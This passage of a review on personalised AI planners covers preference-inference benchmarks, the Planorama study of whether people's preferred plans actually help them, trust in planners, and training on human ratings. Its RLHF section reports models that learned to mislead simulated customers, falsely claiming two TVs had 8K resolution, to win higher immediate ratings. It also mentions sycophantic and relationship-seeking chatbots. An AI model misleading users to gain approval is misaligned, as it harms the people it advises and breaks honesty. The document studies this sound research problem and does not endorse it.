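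| Plan made for | Matches that participant | Matches the other participant |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, habit weighted most | 80% | 40% |
| Kitchen, grouping weighted most | 90% | 40% |
| Living room, space weighted most | 60% | 20% |
| Living room, equal weights | 40% | 50% |

In the kitchen, each plan fitted its own participant about twice as well as it fitted the other participant, so the planner had learned something specific to each person. It put the fruit in the fridge for one and in the bowl for the other, as each had done. The plan for the participant with equal weights fitted the other person slightly better than the person it was for. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and none of them saw or judged the planner's arrangements.

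The feasibility checks kept objects from overlapping, but some of the results were still odd. For both living-room participants, the planner put the throw pillow in a decorative bowl, although both had put it on the sofa. The checks only test whether a placement is physically possible, and a pillow in a bowl is possible, like the knife on the toaster.

### Inferring a preference from a few demonstrations

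Most people won't fill in a questionnaire for their robot, so a planner may have to infer their preferences from a few examples of what they do. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called Preference-based Planning. It has 290 preferences, such as storing perishable food in the fridge or cleaning a surface before putting things on it. In each of 5,000 cases, a model receives three demonstrations in a simulated home or other building, then a vague instruction in a new scene. The demonstrations show more than one habit, so the model has to work out which habit matters for the instruction.

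The researchers defined the preferences, so no real person's wishes are involved. An automatic score counts how many actions would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn the model's plan into a reference plan, so lower is better.

A revised version of the study includes models from 2026. Each model planned in three ways: directly from the demonstrations, after writing down the preference it had inferred, and after receiving the correct preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the demonstrations as video, while GPT-5.5 received an exact written record of the scenes and actions.

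| Type of preference | Model | Plans directly | Writes preference first | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and placement of objects | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Choice and placement of objects | GPT-5.5 | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Order of tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Order of tasks | GPT-5.5 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

Writing the preference down first cut errors by about half or more. It turns three long demonstrations into one sentence, such as "wash fruit before eating", which leaves out details of the old room that don't matter in the new one. An owner could also read and correct that sentence.

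Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail because they can't identify the preference, not because they can't plan with it. The results support this for the choice and placement of objects, where telling the model the preference removed almost all the errors. For the order of tasks, about ten errors remained even with the preference given, so planning was also a problem. Some of those errors may be harmless, because a plan loses points if it satisfies the preference differently from the reference plan.

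The language models followed the literal instruction more than 95% of the time. Their plans were usually adequate for someone, but often wrong for the person in the demonstrations.

### Keeping to preferences when a plan has to change

Plans often have to change partway through, for example because a restaurant is full. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models still respect a user's preferences when this happens. It has 214 tasks in 12 everyday domains, and 94 simulated tools for jobs such as looking up the weather. For each task, the model writes a plan, uses a tool, revises the plan based on the result, and repeats this until it finishes.

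The users are fictional. An automated process generated a profile for each user and 15 to 25 short conversations in which the user's preferences come up indirectly. Human annotators checked both. A fixed judge then marked each model's work against a list of yes-or-no criteria, so nobody with a stake in the plan evaluated it.

| Stage | Preferences respected, average of 15 models | Preferences respected, GPT-5.6 Terra |
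|---|---|---|
| Writing the first plan | 52% | 79% |
| Using tools | 78% | 86% |
| Revising the plan | 19% | 34% |

The figures for revision are low partly because a model passes this stage only if every revision in the task meets every criterion. A model that handled 90% of revisions correctly would pass only about 35% of tasks that needed ten revisions. Models can therefore get most revisions right and still score low, but a user can seldom rely on a model to respect their preferences throughout a long task. Comparisons between models are less certain, because most of the published percentages correspond to a total of 146 tasks, the number rated hard, while a few correspond to all 214.

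Lai and colleagues also gave two smaller models six kinds of help, including reminders and summaries of the user's past conversations. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a profile that the model updated as it worked raised the share of tasks with acceptable revisions from 18% to 52%, but the share of tasks in which it used the tools as the user would want fell from 91% to 71%. All six kinds of help made tool use worse for both models. The models already had the complete conversations without this help, so their problem was applying the information at the right moment.

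### Carrying out preferences with a robot arm

Some preferences are about how to move, which a plan written as a list of actions may not describe. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated robot arm directly from camera images and an instruction. Each of its 312 tasks is an ordinary job, either with a preference or, for comparison, without one. A preference might be to move quickly, to pick up a mug by its handle, or to protect the table, which means putting the mug on a coaster.

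In most of the tests, the model reads the preference in its instructions, so it doesn't have to infer the preference. The researchers chose the preferences and scored the results automatically, using measurements of the robot's path, image checks by another model and records of which objects the robot handled. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were (8.35 out of 10 on average) and how human-like the demonstrations looked, but they didn't rate the robot's performance on the tests.

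The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when the instructions included no preference. When they included a preference about how to handle an object, it completed all of the tasks but averaged only 25% for satisfying the preference. A single run could score 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, so this average suggests that the robot usually did the job in its normal way.

Training on demonstrations of the preferences raised the overall score for satisfying them to 82%, but the trained model scored 28% in rooms with a different layout. After learning two preferences separately, it satisfied both in only 25% of runs. A household robot would have to do much better, because its owner will sometimes move the furniture and will usually have more than two preferences.

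### Preferences that change

None of these tests follows a person whose preferences change. Participants in the household study arranged both rooms in one session of about 20 minutes. The fictional users in PDEU-Bench keep the same preferences while their circumstances change, and LIBERO-PeRM explicitly excludes changing preferences. How well current systems detect such changes is therefore still unknown.

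A calculation shows why this could be difficult. Suppose a parent has put the knife in the drawer 50 times to keep it away from a toddler. The child grows up, and the parent starts leaving the knife on the counter. A robot that counts every observation equally will need 51 examples of the new habit before it changes its prediction. If each new observation instead reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the robot will switch after seven.

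However, if the robot forgets faster and the drawer jams for a week, it will mistake seven knives left on the counter for a change in preference. It can avoid this error by checking what was possible each time, as in the correction for travel habits, but it has to know that the drawer was jammed.

In their survey of personalised agents, Xu and colleagues suggest combining past records, which show the user's stable characteristics, with what the user says and does during the current task, which shows what they want now. Using both would help the parent more if they mentioned the new arrangement than if they just left the knife out without saying anything.

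### Preferences that conflict with the task

A preference can also conflict with the task. If the owner wants nothing on the table but asks for the plate to go there, the robot cannot satisfy both. Li and colleagues tested such conflicts in LIBERO-PeRM with the robot arm. It completed the task and broke the preference in 33% of runs, followed the preference and failed the task in 29%, and failed at both in the remaining 38%. The researchers counted completing the task as correct, but the model showed no clear tendency to prioritize it.

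The robot also performed worse when two preferences conflicted. The researchers gave credit for satisfying either one, which should have made the test easier, but the satisfaction score was 48%, compared with 63% when the robot had one preference at a time.

A symbolic planner handles the conflict over the table more predictably, because whoever wrote the preference as a hard or soft constraint has already decided whether it matters more than the task. That decision depends on the preference as well as the person. An owner who likes an empty table would probably still want the plate, but an owner with a nut allergy would rather have no dinner than one with nuts in it. LIBERO-PeRM doesn't test whether a robot can recognise a conflict and ask the owner what to do.

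## Whether the plans people prefer are the plans that help them

Most of the methods described so far rely on the owner's judgement. But owners usually judge a plan before the robot has carried it out, and they may be poor at predicting which plan will serve them best.

### Liking, trust, acceptance and benefit

Suppose the owner is kneading dough and asks the robot for the plate. The robot proposes two plans, one that leaves the knife on the counter and one that puts it in the drawer. The owner prefers the drawer plan because it leaves the kitchen tidy. They don't much trust the robot, which dropped a mug yesterday, but their hands are full, so they let it go ahead. Ten minutes later they need the knife to divide the dough and have to wash their hands before opening the drawer, so the counter plan would have helped them more.

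| Measure | What a researcher would record | Result for the drawer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which plan the owner prefers on hearing both | Good |
| Trust | How far the owner says they would rely on the robot | Poor |
| Acceptance | Whether the owner lets the robot carry out the plan | Yes |
| Benefit | How much trouble the result saves or causes | Poor |

A researcher could report any one of these as the owner's judgment of the plan. The day-planning study, for example, measured liking, because participants rated their schedules before living through the day.

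People can also trust one adviser more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

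### The Planorama study

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, directly compared how much people liked plans with how much the plans helped them. They built an online interface called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of written plans. Half were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that take several look-ups, such as where the first tsar was born. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the plans, two for each question. The plans told people what to work out at each step, without giving any answers.

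Participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the two at random. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes per question. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer by the second attempt. A plan might therefore look good only because better problem-solvers happened to receive it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a task from the skill of the people who attempt it. Each person has a skill θ. Each combination of a question and a plan has a difficulty β and a number γ for how strongly success depends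 on skill. The probability of a correct first answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))).

With γ = 1, a person of average skill (θ = 0) has a 73% chance of success if the difficulty is −1 and a 27% chance if it is 1. The researchers modelled the time taken for correct answers similarly, so a higher difficulty also means a slower answer. Each question has two plans, and the one with the lower difficulty is more helpful. Because both plans are for the same question, any difference in difficulty comes from the plans.

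### How often preference predicted benefit

The table shows how often each method picked the more helpful of two plans. Guessing would give 50%, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Who or what picked the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, by majority | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o following both plans itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |

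Participants did little better than chance at picking the more helpful plan, and so did the reward models, most of which are trained on human preferences. The reward models were better at predicting which plan people would like, agreeing with the majority on 53% to 67% of the maths questions and 60% to 66% of the trivia questions. When GPT-4o followed the plans, the reward models did worse than chance at predicting which one would help it. In trivia, they picked the right plan 35% to 43% of the time.

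With 150 questions of each type, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the participants' results could reflect either guessing or a modest ability to choose well. GPT-4o's 62.7% is clearly better than chance, so having a program try out the plans may be a slightly better way to identify helpful ones than asking people to read them.

The measure of helpfulness is noisy too, because fewer than ten people, on average, carried out each plan. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and another 50%, and nine people try each. The better plan will come out ahead only about 80% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the measured ranking.

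The study also tested whether participants did better with the plan they had chosen, a comparison that doesn't depend on ranking the plans. Planorama assigned plans at random, so participants sometimes received the plan they had chosen and sometimes the other one. Their accuracy and speed were mostly the same either way. This also counts against the idea that different people need different plans. A planner that learned each participant's choices perfectly would have pleased them more without helping them answer more questions.

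As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that models they didn't test might predict helpfulness better.

### Why people chose the less helpful plan

Most participants preferred the less helpful plan on 129 of the 300 questions. The published percentages imply that most preferred the more helpful plan on 152, and that participants were evenly split on the other 19. Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases to find out why participants had preferred the less helpful plan.

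Some plans failed in ways that were hard to foresee. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Participants preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one participant tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about a competition called Super Smash. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

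Other plans had attractive wording. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, participants preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". Five people searched for the biggest hit and found the wrong film. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. In a maths question, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer. The alternative was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

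People also preferred familiar methods. One question describes a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers per game, and asks how many three-pointers she averages. Most participants chose the plan that works with totals for all 15 games:

345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points, which is 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game.

The other plan starts by dividing by the number of games:

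345 / 15 = 23 points per game, and 23 − 4 − 10 = 9, or 3 three-pointers.

Both plans are correct, but working with smaller numbers makes mistakes less likely. Only 30% of people got the right answer with the plan most participants preferred, compared with 100% with the other plan.

The researchers also tested whether simple features of the plans could explain these choices. Participants tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. The five features tested explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences but no more than about 5% of the variation in helpfulness.

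Asking people to explain their choices may not expose such biases. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a piece of writing, but it had almost no bearing on when they chose help. The effort involved mattered most to their choices, though they ranked it slightly below urgency.

Checking that a plan is correct wouldn't solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts to use the least helpful plans, some by people and some by GPT-4o. In most of them, the steps were right but the person or model made mistakes carrying them out. One plan told people to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and a participant counted six letters instead of seven. A validator would miss these errors because it checks a plan as if every action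 will have its stated effect.

### Wishes and predictions

Planorama asked people to predict which of two plans would help them answer a question faster and more accurately. The researchers had set the goal, and each question had a correct answer. An owner who says "no knives on the toaster" may be expressing a wish, which can't be wrong in the same way. The study is therefore evidence that people are bad at predicting which of two sensible plans will work better, but it doesn't show whether they know what they want.

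Many household preferences combine a wish with a prediction. A parent who wants the knife in the drawer wishes to keep the toddler safe and predicts that the toddler can't open the drawer. The robot should take the parent's word for the wish but has reason to check the prediction.

A robot's owner doesn't have to carry out the plan, so some of the mistakes in Planorama would not occur with a robot in a kitchen. But the robot's gripper may slip or a drawer may stick, and the owner may find these problems just as hard to foresee from a list of actions.

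### Trust in symbolic planners and language models

People who can't judge each plan could still do well by relying on planners that are usually right. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* tested whether people trust a planner more when it is right more often. Thirty participants judged plans for Gripper, a planning competition domain in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. They saw two plans each from Fast Downward, GPT-4o, GPT-4o with explanations, and GPT-4o with the option of a revision.

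Participants rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 after seeing a plan. With Fast Downward and plain GPT-4o, they then accepted or rejected the plan, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust again. With the other two versions, they saw the explanation or revision before deciding. They earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

| Planner | Correct plans | Trust before | Trust after | Good decisions, out of 2 |
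|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 100% | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 50% | – | – | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with a revision | 50% | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Trust in Fast Downward started higher and rose significantly, while trust in plain GPT-4o hardly changed. But the researchers had fixed the share of correct GPT-4o plans at 50%. The result shows that people trust a planner that is always right more than one that is wrong half the time, at least when someone tells them which plans were wrong. We can't infer from it how much people would trust a current language model, whose plans may be valid far more often.

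Gripper also gives people little reason to prefer one working plan over another. The goal is to get each ball into the right room, and few people care which gripper carried it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the day-planning study, in which people gave more positive ratings to the language model's schedules. Participants in that study were judging how well a schedule suited them, while the Gripper participants were judging whether a plan worked.

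A participant who accepted every plan without judging any of them would make 2 good decisions with Fast Downward and 1 with any version of GPT-4o. So the gap between 1.76 and 1.52 good decisions, which was not statistically significant, can't show that symbolic planners' plans are easier to judge.

Explanations significantly improved people's decisions about GPT-4o's plans but did not significantly affect trust. The improvement is not surprising, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it. A language model that explains its own plan may not detect the plan's faults.

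When people had the option of a revision, the tendency was the opposite: they had more trust and made fewer good decisions than with plain GPT-4o, although neither difference was statistically significant. The revised plan came from the same model and was no more certain to be correct. The researchers suggest that people may have checked it less carefully because they assumed the revision had fixed any mistakes. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be a problem for planners that develop a plan over several rounds of criticism, as Smith proposed for the Mars rovers.

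### Trust without feedback

Participants in that experiment learned whether the plans were correct, which rarely happens so quickly in everyday life. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

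When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers regard the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they had evidence of mistakes. People found the questions hard to answer alone, so the results may not apply to a plan with an obvious fault.

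However, faults in everyday plans are often hard to see. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people work with a language-model assistant that planned and then carried out six simulated tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Three of the plans were flawed and three had the maximum quality score of 5. Participants' trust was appropriate in at least 75% of cases for the good plans but in at most 27% for the flawed ones, because most people trusted the flawed plans too. Across all tasks, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056.

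Plan quality made a large difference to the outcome. The assistant completed 1.8% of tasks correctly with plans that scored 1 or 2, 59% with plans that scored 3 or 4, and 66.7% with plans that scored 5. One flawed plan put two actions into a single step, so the assistant missed a payment. This fault looks harmless on the page, and people may miss it even if they readily reject a plan that leaves a knife on a toaster.

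Letting people change a plan until they like it can make it worse. Some participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out. Their edits raised the average score of the plan with the missed payment from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the average scores of the three good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one of the tasks with a good plan, the assistant reached the correct result for 89% to 95% of the people who couldn't edit the plan and 75% to 82% of those who could.

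Explanations written by a language model are also less useful than the handmade ones in the Gripper experiment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people AI answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, judging by the published rates, about 53% of the wrong ones. When an explanation argued for the answer, people accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. When it gave arguments both for and against, they accepted 68% of the right ones and about 47% of the wrong ones. This was the only type of explanation that clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers.

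Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the model's full reasoning made correct judgements just as often (60.4%), mainly because they accepted more right answers. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, a robot could easily offer arguments on both sides: "The drawer keeps the counter clear, but you may need the knife again soon."

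### What happens when models learn from ratings

These errors affect more than the individual choice because developers use people's ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer plans that look helpful, the model learns to write such plans whether or not they help.

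In Planorama, people's preferences matched measured helpfulness 53.8% of the time across both types of question. If popularity and helpfulness both followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.12, so making plans one standard deviation more popular would make them only about 0.12 standard deviations more helpful. Noise in the measurements makes this estimate too low, but it also assumes that the link between popularity and helpfulness still holds after training, which it may not.

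Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a case where higher satisfaction came with worse outcomes. They trained small language models to advise simulated customers who were choosing between three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As the models learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution, when neither did.

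This happens because a rating given before the outcome depends on what the customer believes. If b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to an outcome s, and U(s) is how good that outcome would be, the customer values the advice at

Σ b(s) · U(s).

The model can increase this value by giving better advice, or by making the customer too optimistic, which changes b without changing what happens. Liang and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the purchase and its outcome before giving the rating. The simulation replaces b(s) with a probability p(s) that doesn't depend on the adviser's claims. The simulation may contain errors, but the adviser can't gain by misleading the customer.

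They then tested both kinds of adviser with 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

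The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to choose the second model.

### Whether feedback after the outcome would solve the problem

These results support asking people what they think of a plan after it has been carried out. Experience can also correct people's general opinion of a tool. In a laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants who used language models came to think less of the models' help between the second and eighth weeks, while those who had to work without the models increasingly believed that they would have helped.

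One difficulty is the cost. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 to collect enough feedback on 300 pairs of plans, or about $13 per pair, even though some participants received course credit instead of money. Liang and colleagues used 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice, which would cost about $147,000 at the same rate. A large AI company could afford this, but testing plans for a week's meals or a house move would cost far more than testing plans for Planorama's tasks, which took at most three minutes each. Testing dangerous plans on real people would also be unethical. Simulating outcomes avoids both problems, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple version may not be enough for long processes with several stages.

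The feedback is also incomplete, because people experience only the plan they chose. An owner whose robot always puts the knife away never finds out whether leaving it on the counter would have been more convenient. In Liang and colleagues' test, participants who bought nothing didn't learn anything about the products they had turned down. Planorama avoided this problem by randomly assigning people different plans. A robot could try both places for the knife on different days, if its owner agreed.

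Rare harms are harder to deal with. Suppose the toddler has a 1% chance each day of opening the drawer and reaching the knife. The chance that this doesn't happen in 50 days is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The parent would probably give the plan 50 good ratings, all based on real outcomes, and the robot would become more confident in it before an accident led to the first bad rating.

Other harms build up too slowly to show in a rating. Two studies of chatbots as companions and advisers suggest that detecting such harms can take weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with its users made them feel better right after a conversation. Over a month, this effect faded, and users' psychological and social health did not improve. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less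 satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 adults for three weeks to study how flattering advice affects their relationships with other people. Ratings after each conversation would have missed both results. A planner that does everything for its owner could also cause slow harm, for instance if the owner gradually forgets how to cook, but neither study tested this.

A better question can sometimes get people to consider later consequences without waiting for them. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 200 people compared ordinary chatbot responses with responses designed to make users less dependent on the chatbot's opinion. They chose the second kind 46% of the time by default and 53% when asked to consider long-term goals such as self-discovery. The change is small, and it shows what people prefer on reflection rather than what would benefit them, but asking the question takes almost no effort.

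Balepur and colleagues suggest saving expensive feedback for selected cases, asking experts such as teachers when those experts can judge better than users, and training people to look past superficial features. They also warn that a system built only to maximise helpfulness could become paternalistic. Everyone in Planorama had agreed to aim for quick, correct answers, but the owner of a kitchen may knowingly choose the less convenient plan because they like a clear counter. A robot that has noticed how often the owner needs the knife again could tell them, ask whether to leave the knife out, and do as they say.
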